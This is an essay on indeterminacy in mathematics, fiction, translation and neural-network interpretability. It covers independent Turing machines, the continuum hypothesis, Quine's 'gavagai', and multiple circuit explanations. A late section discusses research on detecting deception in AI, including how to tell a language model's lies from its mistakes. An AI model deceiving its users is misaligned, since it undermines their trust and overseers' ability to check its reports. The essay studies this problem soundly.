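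This makes the new proof easier to trust. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's underlying logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, and a cautious person might not believe everything it implies about infinite sets, but they don't need to in order to trust the result. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break the inequality, and a calculation in Lean could confirm that it does. Lean would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation. So the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, whether or not the infinite sets exist.

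The argument does not extend to the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If it is false, there is a last pair, but no finite calculation would show that a given pair is the last. So even if we knew the conjecture was independent of PA, we could not tell from that alone whether it was true. (The argument would extend to a bolder conjecture, that for every *n* above 2 there is a twin pair between *n* and *n*², because a finite search could confirm any counterexample.) Most mathematicians would still say that the pairs either stop or don't. On that view, the twin prime question has a determinate answer whatever PA can prove.

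### A machine that looks for a contradiction

Goldbach's conjecture only illustrates what would follow if it were independent. Turing machines can provide a statement of the same form that really is independent of set theory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Its number of *states* measures how long the table is. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine that works through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1.

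If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. A consistent ZF could still wrongly prove that the machine halts, so the wiki also assumes that ZF is sound, meaning that it proves no falsehoods of this sort. Under both assumptions, "this machine never halts" is independent of ZF. It is also true, since every step is a mechanical check and none will find a contradiction.

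The machine is fairly small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built an earlier machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It had 7,910 states and did not look for a contradiction in ZF: whether it halts depends on a statement that the logician Harvey Friedman devised. By August 2025 the record for machines that ZF cannot settle stood at 432 states. Then people working with AI systems began to improve on it. There were four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026, and the last of them, Vladimir Reshetnikov's, has 215 states. It was the smallest known at the end of that month. (A machine with 192 states, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in November, does the same job for New Foundations, a different set theory.)

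These machines also raise questions whose answers are numbers. Of all the 215-state machines that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, one runs longest, and the number of steps it takes is BB(215), where BB stands for "busy beaver". If ZF could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove its own consistency, because one could run the contradiction-seeking machine for that many steps, and if it were still going, it would never stop. So ZF cannot prove the value, although it is hard to believe that there isn't one. The first busy beaver number whose value ZF cannot prove is between BB(6) and BB(215), and Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

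If we add to ZFC the axiom that there is an "inaccessible cardinal", a kind of very large infinite set, we can prove that ZF is consistent and that the machine runs for ever. But the stronger theory can't settle the question for every machine. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that can't be settled even by a theory that goes well beyond inaccessible cardinals. However many axioms we add, there will be a machine that runs for ever but that we can't prove does so, as long as a computer could list the axioms and they prove no falsehoods about such machines. This seems to be a limit on what we can prove, not a reason to doubt that there is a fact about whether each machine halts.

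### Is "finite" exact?

All of this assumes that "finite" has an exact meaning. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture must be a finite number, and a proof must have finitely many lines. But the axioms of arithmetic do not determine which numbers are finite.

We can see why by adding a new name, *c*, to PA, along with infinitely many new axioms: *c* is greater than 0, *c* is greater than 1, *c* is greater than 2, and so on. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, because any proof of one would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and if the largest number in them is a million, we can take *c* to be a million and one. A structure that satisfies all the axioms then exists, by a basic theorem of logic. In it, *c* is a "number" larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a structure a *nonstandard model*. If ZF is consistent, there are nonstandard models of PA in which the contradiction-seeking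 machine does halt, after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number.

The natural response, that *c* isn't really a number because one cannot reach it from 0 in finitely many steps, doesn't help someone who wants to know what "finitely many" means.

Field's answer to Silver therefore depended on whether "finite" is determinate. If it is, the argument about Goldbach's conjecture is correct. If it is indeterminate, the argument fails, because every "genuine" number might pass the test while the general statement still lacked a determinate truth value. A supervaluationist would say that some admissible sharpenings of "number" include numbers beyond the ordinary ones, and that one of these might not be the sum of two primes. The conjecture would then be true on some sharpenings and false on others, like "he is tall" said of a man of medium height.

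Unlike "tall", "finite" has no borderline cases that anyone could point to, even if it is indeterminate. Franzen (1998) points out in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* that there is no range of doubtful numbers between those that are clearly finite and those that are clearly not.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed using time, which lies outside mathematics, to fix the meaning of "finite". Suppose that time goes on without end and that there are never infinitely many events, spaced at least a second apart, between a first event and a last. Then we can say that there are finitely many sheep in a field if we can match each sheep with a different tick of a clock that ticks at most once a second, using only ticks between some first tick and some last one. "Event", "earlier" and "second" are words about the physical world, and their meaning seems secure. A nonstandard number of sheep would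 need more ticks than there are between any two events.

Franzen replies that this does not help anyone who really doubts that "finite" is determinate. The assumption about time is that there are never *infinitely many* ticks between two events, and a doubter will find that no clearer than a statement about infinitely many numbers. Field concedes the point. He was addressing people who are inclined to think that "finite" is determinate but cannot see how it could be. If the meaning of "finite" depends on how we use it, and we use it by accepting certain statements that have nonstandard models, then something else must make its meaning determinate.

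Even for that audience, the proposal has an odd consequence if time has an end. The number of ticks would then be limited, so the assumption would be false, and Field accepts that we would have to learn to live with the conclusion that "finite" is radically indeterminate. A discovery about the end of the universe could therefore bear on Goldbach's conjecture, which few people would expect.

Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman raise the question without relying on physics in *A Metasemantic Challenge for Mathematical Determinacy* (2020). They put two constraints on any account of what makes arithmetical language determinate. It must explain this by what people do and how they are placed in the world, without an unexplained mental power to grasp numbers. It also must not credit people with abilities that no computer could have. But if a computer could in principle reproduce everything we do with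 arithmetical words, it could list every arithmetical statement our practice commits us to. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if that list is consistent, it leaves out some arithmetical statements along with their negations. Our practice does not seem to settle whether those statements are true, and under these constraints nothing else could.

One can object that "nothing settles it" does not follow from "our rules do not prove it". The rules of chess do not include the number of possible games, but they determine it. The reply is that anything the rules of chess determine can be worked out by a finite calculation, while the doubt is about questions that no finite calculation can settle.

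Zachary Goodsell does not try to explain how our words become determinate. In *Arithmetic is Determinate* (2022) he sets out to prove that they are, in a logic that has plural expressions such as "these things" and a way of saying "it is determinate that". In outline, the reasoning is:

1. Take the natural numbers, and call those things the Ns. Whether something is one of some given things is never indeterminate, so it is determinate which things are among the Ns.
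2. Zero is one of the Ns, and so is the successor of each of them. Both facts are determinate.
3. By mathematical induction, any things that include zero and the successor of each of their members include every number. So it is determinate that every number is one of the Ns.
4. Zero is determinately a number, and the successor of anything that is determinately a number is determinately a number as well. So, by induction again, every one of the Ns is determinately a number.
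5. It is therefore determinate that the numbers are exactly the Ns. If adding and multiplying are determinate too, so is every statement of arithmetic.

The same proof would not show that "tall" is determinate. We can call the tall men the Ts, and it will be determinate who is among the Ts, but nothing like induction shows that the Ts are determinately all the tall men. Someone who doubts that "finite" is determinate will probably question the fourth step, which applies induction to the word "determinately", or deny that talk of "these things" is as exact as the first step requires when there are infinitely many of them. The proof may not change anyone's mind, but it does show that a person who finds "finite" indeterminate must also find some very plain reasoning about pluralities indeterminate or invalid.

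A further problem with this doubt is that proofs and formulas are finite strings of symbols, so if "finite" is indeterminate, then so is "PA cannot prove this". Field himself notes this about "formally undecidable", although he thinks it makes no difference in the end. But the doubt began with facts about what PA cannot rule out, and we could establish those facts only because every proof is finite. This does not refute the doubter, who may be content to borrow the notion of finiteness for the sake of argument. It is still a good reason to treat arithmetical questions as determinate, even without an agreed explanation of what makes them so.

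### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because each *n* pairs with 2*n*. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (all the points on a line) than whole numbers. Given any numbered list of infinite decimals, one can construct a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, the second in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, so no list contains all the real numbers.

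The continuum hypothesis (CH), which Cantor put forward in 1878, says that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers, so no such set has a size in between.

In 1938 Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot refute CH if they are consistent. He described a universe of *constructible* sets, which contains only sets definable, stage by stage, from sets already built. All the axioms of ZFC hold in it, and so does CH. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms cannot prove CH either. He invented *forcing*, a method that adds new sets to a model of set theory while keeping the axioms true. By adding enough new real numbers, he obtained models with infinite sizes between those of the integers and the reals.

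Unlike Goldbach's conjecture, CH has no form that would let us infer its truth from its independence. Neither construction changes the whole numbers, so adding CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorem about them, and whether a machine halts does not depend on CH.

What this implies about CH depends on whether the word "set" is more like "field" or more like "whole number". Algebraists call any system of numbers a field if one can add, subtract, multiply and divide in it in the usual way. The field axioms do not settle whether 2 has a square root. It has one among the real numbers but not among the fractions. Nobody regards this as a mystery, because the axioms were never meant to describe a single system. The axioms of arithmetic are meant to describe a single system, and their nonstandard models look like accidental by-products. If "set" is like "field", Gödel and Cohen have told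 us all there is to know about CH, but if it is like "whole number", they have shown only that we need better axioms.

### The search for a new axiom

Gödel thought we needed better axioms. In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947) he argued that sets form a definite reality, and that if the accepted axioms leave CH open, they do not describe that reality completely. He thought we might accept new axioms because they develop our concept of set or, much as in physics, because they have fruitful consequences. He expected CH to turn out to be false.

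One success of his programme is *projective determinacy*, a principle that settles many questions about fairly simple sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. It follows from axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist, and Clarke-Doane writes in *What is Absolute Undecidability?* that most people who know the evidence may well accept it. But the same axioms do not decide CH, because forcing can make CH true or false while those axioms still hold.

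Experts have proposed other axioms that decide the continuum hypothesis (CH), but they disagree about whether it should come out true or false. Keith Devlin has found it plausible that all sets are constructible, which would make CH true. Matthew Foreman's "generic large cardinal" axioms also make it true, if they are consistent. Around 2001 Hugh Woodin argued that we should want a theory that settles every question about sets at CH's level, with answers that forcing can never overturn. He showed that any such theory makes CH false if an unproved conjecture holds. He has since developed a different programme, whose main axiom, "V = Ultimate-L", would make CH true.

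Someone who thinks that CH has an answer can take the variety as a sign of an active science. Donald Martin, a leading contributor to the theory of projective determinacy, was less optimistic in 1976. Clarke-Doane quotes him as saying that, until someone finds a new axiom that decides CH, the case for thinking the concept of set too unclear to fix CH's truth value "will continue to grow stronger". Fifty years later, there are several such axioms, but mathematicians have not agreed on any of them.

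In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, each with its own concept of set, and that the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true in some and false in others. In his view, what we know about how to move between the two kinds of universe settles the question. He thinks no one will find a "dream solution", in which CH or its negation is derived from an obviously true principle, because we know too much about both kinds of universe for this to work.

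Chris Freiling's argument about darts (1986) comes closest to the dream. Suppose each point *x* on a line has a list *S*(*x*) of points, no longer than the list of whole numbers. Two darts thrown at the line land at *x* and *y*. The line has so many more points than *S*(*x*) that the second dart will almost certainly miss *S*(*x*), and since the order of throwing makes no difference, the first will almost certainly miss *S*(*y*). So however we choose the lists, there should be two points neither of which is on the other's list.

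If CH is true, this is wrong, because we can then arrange all the points in an order in which each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. Let the list *S*(*x*) consist of *x* and its predecessors. Of any two points, the earlier one is then on the later one's list. So anyone who accepts the principle about darts has to reject CH.

Few mathematicians have done so. They have long known that some sets of points are too irregular to have a probability, so they distrust the intuition about darts when such sets are involved. Hamkins expects any other candidate to fail too, because people will stop finding a principle obvious once they see that it rules out universes they know well. His argument seems right about principles that are supposed to be obvious at a glance. It is weaker against Gödel's other idea, that mathematicians might gradually come to accept an axiom because of its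 consequences.

Peter Koellner objects in *Hamkins on the Multiverse* that Hamkins cannot limit his view to CH. The universes he allows include some with nonstandard whole numbers, so the question of whether ZF is consistent will also have different answers in different universes. Hamkins accepts this. But his view rests on theorems about which models exist if ZF is consistent, and it is not clear what those theorems establish if consistency has no fixed meaning. A more modest pluralist could keep the whole numbers fixed and let only the larger sets vary. She would then have to explain why "all the whole numbers" has an exact meaning when "all the sets of whole numbers" does not.

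### Feferman's test for a definite question

Solomon Feferman offered a way to make that difference precise. He thought that we have a clear idea of the whole numbers, because we understand how to keep adding 1, but no comparably clear idea of an *arbitrary* set of them, one that need not follow any rule. In *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011), he proposed using the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not, only where the subject matter is definite. Elsewhere he would use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume this law. The question of whether P is true then counts as definite if we can prove "P or not P".

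Feferman's system allows excluded middle for statements about only the members of given sets, and uses intuitionistic logic for statements about the whole universe of sets. The whole numbers form a set, so the system proves "P or not P" for every statement P of arithmetic. For the test, Feferman also assumed that the real numbers form a set, which makes every statement about real numbers definite too. But CH is about all *sets* of real numbers, and the system does not assume that these form a set. Feferman conjectured that the system could not prove "CH or not CH".

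Michael Rathjen's *Indefiniteness in Semi-Intuitionistic Set Theories* (2016) proved him right. The proof combines forcing with realisability, which extracts from a constructive proof of "P or Q" some information about which of the two holds. Forcing can change whether CH is true, but the information extracted from a proof of "CH or not CH" could not change to match.

The result is elegant, and it turns an informal claim about clarity into one that can be proved or refuted. But it depends heavily on which totalities the system treats as definite. If we add the assumption that all the sets of real numbers form a set, as they do in ZFC, CH becomes a statement about the members of given sets, so "CH or not CH" follows immediately. The theorem therefore shows that CH is indefinite *if* the real numbers are a definite totality and the sets of them are not. Koellner thinks Feferman's case ultimately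 rests on judgements about which concepts are clear. People who find the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers clear enough have no reason to adopt the system.

Failing to prove "CH or not CH" also doesn't prove that there is no fact of the matter. In intuitionistic logic the negation of "P or not P" is a contradiction, so no consistent system of this sort can prove this negation. Rathjen's theorem puts the mathematician in much the same position as Wright's person in a quandary, who has no right to claim either that there is an answer or that there isn't.

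### Can one give up on the hypothesis and keep the axioms?

Feferman and Martin never doubted that the ordinary axioms of mathematics are determinate. They thought CH was special because it seems undecidable in a deeper way than being independent of one particular list of axioms. This "absolute" undecidability would have to apply to CH but not to the usual axioms, and give us a reason to think that whatever it applies to is indeterminate. Clarke-Doane argues that nothing meets all three conditions.

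Devlin thinks it plausible that all sets are constructible, and Foreman thinks his own axioms are plausible. Either would decide CH. It would therefore be circular to argue that CH is absolutely undecidable because no *plausible* axioms decide it, since that argument assumes both of them are wrong.

It doesn't seem to help to say instead that CH is independent of the axioms that most mathematicians *find* plausible. Most mathematicians have no view about axioms and could not list those of any set theory. If only experts count, the usual axioms are in doubt too, since people who work on the foundations of mathematics disagree about them. Majority opinion is also a strange basis for indeterminacy. Foreman's axioms might have won a majority if he had trained more graduate students, but it is hard to believe that CH would then have had an answer.

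On Clarke-Doane's preferred reading, a statement is absolutely undecidable if two people could disagree about it without either making a mistake in logic, misunderstanding the concepts or failing in some other way that we could identify without first deciding who is right. Woodin and Devlin seem to disagree about CH in this way. This reading also explains why undecidability might matter. Water and electrons act on us, which helps to fix what our words for them refer to even when our ideas are hazy. Numbers and sets don't act on us, so only our concepts can fix what our words for them refer to. If those concepts allow two faultless answers, perhaps nothing picks out one of them as correct.

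On this reading, though, the usual axioms are no better off. Michael Potter has challenged the axiom of choice, and Peter Aczel the axiom of foundation, which says roughly that no set is a member of itself, directly or through a chain of other sets. Hermann Weyl rejected the axiom on which calculus depends, that every nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Edward Nelson rejected mathematical induction. None of them seems to have been confused. If anything, disagreement about CH is more likely to come from a mistake in logic than disagreement about choice or induction. Woodin's argument of 2001 relied on an unproved conjecture and Foreman's axioms may be inconsistent, while most of the relevant theorems about choice and induction are already known.

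If we could explain Nelson's view by saying he meant something else by "number", we could also say that Woodin and Foreman might mean different things by "set". Clarke-Doane adds that if every consistent concept had its own universe of objects, asking whether CH is "really" true would be like asking whether a bank is "really" a place that keeps money. Nelson's objections are philosophical, but Woodin's argument also depends on a philosophical view about the nature of sets.

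One difference remains despite this argument. If ZF is inconsistent, the machine with 215 states will halt, and anyone who said it wouldn't will have been wrong by any standard. The same reasoning applies to any statement that every number passes some mechanical check, since one failure would refute it. It does not apply to the axiom of choice or the axiom behind calculus, which do not have this form.

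Clarke-Doane therefore leaves two options for those who argue that CH is indeterminate because it is undecidable. They can give up the argument and hold that every well-formed mathematical question has an answer, CH included, even though reasoners with no identifiable fault could be almost completely wrong about mathematics. Or they can keep the argument and accept that very few interesting mathematical statements are determinate. He suspects most will prefer the first.

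## Interpretation: too little evidence or nothing to find

Like sets, fictional characters do not act on us, so whatever is true of them has to come from what people have written and thought. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote whether Sherlock Holmes had an odd or even number of hairs on his head when he first met Dr Watson, and he presumably never thought about it. A barber could have answered the same question about Caesar by counting. A time traveller could read every draft of the Holmes stories and question Conan Doyle, but could not count Holmes's hairs, because Holmes never existed.

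On the usual account of truth in fiction, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, a statement is true in a story if it holds in every possible world compatible with the story. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Holmes lives on Baker Street in all of these worlds. He has an odd number of hairs in some and an even number in others, so neither answer is true in the story, although "odd or even" is. The worlds play the same role here as admissible sharpenings do for "tall".

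In *Fictional Reality*, Blumberg and Holguín (2024) defend a kind of view that Lewis dismissed as absurd. They hold that exactly one of these worlds is the world of the story, so Holmes has a definite number of hairs, though nobody, including Conan Doyle, can know what it is. One of their arguments is that people can be curious about such questions. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* may wonder whether Elizabeth Bennet died in her seventies, and it is hard to say what the reader is wondering if they already know that neither answer is true.

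That is a fair point, but defenders of the view also have to explain what picks out the one world when neither the text nor the author's intentions do, which is harder. Ockham's followers likewise have to explain what makes one branch the actual future, but they can at least say that we will eventually find out which branch it was. The ordinary view, that there is no fact about the number of Holmes's hairs, seems better, because we can check everything that might have fixed the number and see that none of it does. It is much less clear when we have checked everything for a real speaker, who has a brain and surroundings as well as words.

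### Two manuals for one language

The philosopher W. V. Quine put the problem in terms of translation in his book *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets people whose language no outsider has ever learned, and his only evidence is their behaviour. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) quotes Quine's description of the first steps. The linguist hears someone say "Gavagai" where he would have said "Rabbit", tries the word himself when rabbits are about, and looks for signs of approval. He can find the words for "and" and "not" by comparing when people accept a compound sentence with when they accept its parts. After that, he has to guess how the other sentences divide into words and pair those words with English ones.

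More than one set of guesses may work. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit, so "gavagai" might mean either. The linguist could point first at a rabbit's ear and then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this he needs the local word for "is the same as". Suppose he thinks it is "plee":

| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
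| "gavagai" | rabbit | attached part of a rabbit |
| "plee" | is the same as | belongs to the same whole as |
| His question | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same whole as that one? |

People say yes when he points twice at one rabbit and no when he points at two different rabbits, which fits both manuals. He runs into trouble only if he mixes the manuals. If he translated "gavagai" using the second and "plee" using the first, he would take people to be saying that an ear is the same thing as a foot.

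Quine thought the linguist had missed nothing, because in his view there is nothing more to meaning than "what these fumbling procedures can come up with". He also made a bolder claim, that two manuals could translate a whole sentence in ways that are not even loosely equivalent. "Gavagai" is not an example of this, because "There's a rabbit" and "There's an attached rabbit part" are true on exactly the same occasions. Quine later described the bolder claim as only a conjecture.

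### Is translation worse off than physics?

Evidence can also fail to settle a question in physics. *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* (2012) quotes Quine's view that two theories in physics may contradict each other even though no possible observation counts against either. One theory might say that space is curved, and another that space is flat but bodies shrink and stretch as they move, so that every measurement comes out the same. Quine still thought that at most one could be true, because bodies either change size in this way or they don't.

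*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains why Quine treated translation differently. Two accounts are *empirically equivalent* if they are compatible with the same possible evidence. They are *physically equivalent* if they are compatible with the same arrangements of the world's fundamental physical states. The two theories of space are only empirically equivalent, since they disagree about what is physically going on, so there is a fact about which is right. Quine held that rival translation manuals can be physically equivalent as well. By "no fact of the matter", he meant that both manuals would fit even if we knew the state of every particle in the speakers and the rabbits. This applies only to the choice between the two manuals. There are still plenty of facts about "gavagai", and both manuals would be wrong if people had said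 it only when they saw horses.

(The definition asks for more than Quine's argument delivers. It requires the two manuals to stand or fall together however the world might have been, and the example shows at most that both fit the world as it is. The weaker claim is enough for his purposes, because if both manuals fit every actual physical fact, then no such fact chooses between them.)

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine was holding linguistics to a special standard. He argued that physicists' hypotheses also go beyond the evidence, so if a physicist may pick the best theory and call it true, a linguist may too. On this view, the "gavagai" example shows only that linguistics is a science like any other. Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation comes on top of the ordinary shortage of evidence. Suppose we knew the whole truth about nature, including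 what nobody could ever observe. We would then know whether bodies stretch as they move, but both translation manuals would still fit everything we knew.

Quine's reply answers Chomsky only if the whole truth about nature is compatible with both manuals. Quine reached that conclusion by considering only how people are disposed to speak and respond. Other physical facts might bear on the choice, such as what happens in speakers' brains, or which things cause them to use a word. Suppose that people have one brain mechanism for keeping track of whole animals and another for attending to their parts, and that only the first is active when they say "gavagai". Most of us would take that as strong evidence that the word means "rabbit". A defender of the second manual could redescribe the first mechanism as one that keeps track of parts that belong together, but she would then be reinterpreting neuroscience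 as well as a foreign language.

One can also reject Quine's standard altogether and hold that a speaker simply does mean rabbits by "gavagai", even if no set of physical facts amounts to her meaning that. This view has some appeal because she seems to know what she means without studying her own behaviour. But anyone who holds it must explain how children come to share her meaning when they can learn only from what people say and do.

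Quine would be wrong about the word "rabbit" if we found a physical difference that everyone accepted as making it the right translation. We would have strong evidence for his view if we found two complete translation manuals for a real language that disagreed about whole sentences but fitted everything known about its speakers' behaviour and brains. Quine never produced such a pair. Neither discovery would settle which kinds of fact *ought* to count, which is a philosophical question. Bostrom complains that Quine never said exactly what counts as evidence for a manual, and Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, remark on how many interpretations of Quine there are. Bostrom concluded in 1995 that nobody had given a good argument for or against Quine's thesis, and he guessed that translation is indeterminate only to a small degree.

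### Rival explanations of a neural network

A neural network should be easier to interpret than someone speaking an unfamiliar language, because researchers can record every number inside the network and run it again with any part changed. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain what algorithm a network carries out and which of its parts carry it out. If two such explanations both fit the evidence, is one of them wrong?

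Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. First they tried every way of deleting parts of the network, and found 85 *circuits*, or sub-networks, that still gave the right answer every time. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, 45,543 in all.

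They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building "exclusive or" from simpler gates and looking for neurons that matched the gates. They tested the matches by intervening on the network, copying the activity of some neurons from one run into another and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways of matching them to the network.

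The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

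These totals count explanations that conflict in different ways. A circuit passes the first test if it can do the task with the rest of the network removed. Two circuits can both pass, so the test doesn't show which one the intact network relies on. Researchers can investigate that by disabling each circuit inside the full network, and they may find that it relies on both.

The many readings of a single circuit raise another problem. Suppose that a neuron responds to the two inputs as follows, and that a researcher has to label its activity as 0 or 1:

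| Inputs | Activity | Label if 1 starts at 0.3 | Label if 1 starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold the neuron is an OR gate, and with the higher one it is an AND gate. If other neurons supply what the output needs, both labels can be consistent with everything the network does on ordinary inputs. A researcher might still be able to tell which label is right by forcing the activity from 0.5 up to 0.9, or down to 0.1. If only the second change affects the output, the network is using the neuron as an OR gate. But if the output responds equally to both changes, neither label is better than the other. The activity has three levels and each label allows for only two, so there is no fact about which gate the neuron really is.

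Méloux and colleagues compare their results to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough.

An explanation can also fit too easily. To explain a network as running an algorithm, we need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions every network fits every algorithm. It also reports a perfect fit for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The problem is like one in Bostrom's example of a program that translates German into excellent English but puts "It is not the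 case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful to anyone with a secretary who could cross those words out, but the secretary would be doing part of the translating, just as a complicated enough map does part of the computing.

Allowing only linear maps, which are much simpler, avoids this result. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training goes on, a simpler map is enough for a perfect fit. So a simple map that fits does tell us something about a network, although nobody has a principled rule for how simple the map must be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper named after a brain scan that seemed to show signs of social emotion in a dead fish, gives a similar warning. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate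 and testing it against definite alternatives.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. They may be right about both, but two explanations could still tie for the best fit.

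The problem does not seem to be confined to tiny networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where searches for circuits find different sets of parts that do the same thing. If these sets really are interchangeable, the explanations describe the same function and differ only in where they locate it. Some of the variation is a measurement fault that a better search method could reduce. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

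*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how an experiment could settle a dispute over whether twelve neurons in a small language model store facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. When Yavuz set these neurons to zero, the right answer's lead over the wrong one on questions about capital cities fell by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the twelve neurons the values they had for other capital cities changed almost nothing. They seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all these questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about Paris.

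In a second experiment, Yavuz took a model that answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* and overwrote twelve of its neurons with their values from an easier question whose answer is "Simba". Across three models and a range of similar riddles, this made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the model to the wrong answer. Anyone who asks for *the* group responsible in one of those 17 cases wrongly assumes there is only one. We know what every subset of the twelve does, and there is no further fact about which group is the real one.

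### What does a model believe?

Researchers who study deception in AI need to know what models believe, because a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the task as working out a system's beliefs and goals from all the computational facts about it, and traces this task back to Quine. Whether those facts are enough depends on what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Chalmers notes that theories based only on how a system *uses* a state often leave this indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly also consider what the state carries information about. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, which would make some disputes about what a system "really" believes partly verbal.

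Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They accept that this definition may not single out one set of beliefs. Suppose a man gets to work without his keycard and says that he left it at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface. Asking him might not help, because he may form a belief about the bed only when someone mentions it.

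Much of the difficulty with language models, though, is an ordinary lack of evidence. We know roughly what animals want, so we can often infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, we are unsure what it wants and what it believes. A model that says something false may be mistaken, may be trying to mislead, or may have taken the prompt as a request to play a role. These explanations predict different behaviour in some situations, such as when the model has to act on the information rather than just talk about it. Better experiments could therefore supply some of the missing evidence, but they are hard to design because changing the situation can also change what the model believes.

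*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a correct interpretation only because speakers have intentions, which language models lack. If so, when a model writes "I went to the bank", there is no fact about which kind of bank it means, or even about whether the sentence means anything. Chalmers mentions the opposing view that models inherit the meanings of the languages they use. This seems more plausible for the sentence as a whole, since an English sentence is still English when a machine produces it, but it does not settle which kind of bank the model means.

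Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with two possible results. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They estimated a model's degree of belief, a single number *z* between 0 and 1, from some of its answers and used *z* to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

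So for questions like these, a capable model behaves much as if it had one degree of belief per case. But the decisions alone do not fix what number that is. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)=a+b\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), and *a* and *b* can differ from question to question. If we double logit(*z*) in every case and halve every *b*, all the predicted decisions stay exactly the same, but a belief of 0.6 becomes 0.69. No number of further decisions of this kind could tell us which of the two was right.

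Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centred on what it believes. One could instead use the odds at which it will bet. The choice matters less with the most capable models, because their statements and bets mostly agree. But suppose a weaker model states that an event is 60 per cent likely, yet declines a bet on it at two to one, which is worth taking if the probability is above a third. More questions could show whether this was a slip. If the model did this consistently, we could fully describe how it states probabilities and how it bets, and there might be no further fact about whether it "really" believed 0.6 or something under a third.

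We may also have to say whose belief we mean. When Smolin and Wilder let models reason before answering, the models' beliefs changed as they reasoned, so a model may believe one thing at the start of a conversation and another by the end. "What does this model believe?" can have a clear answer for each conversation but not for the model as a whole.

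## What to believe and do when there is no fact

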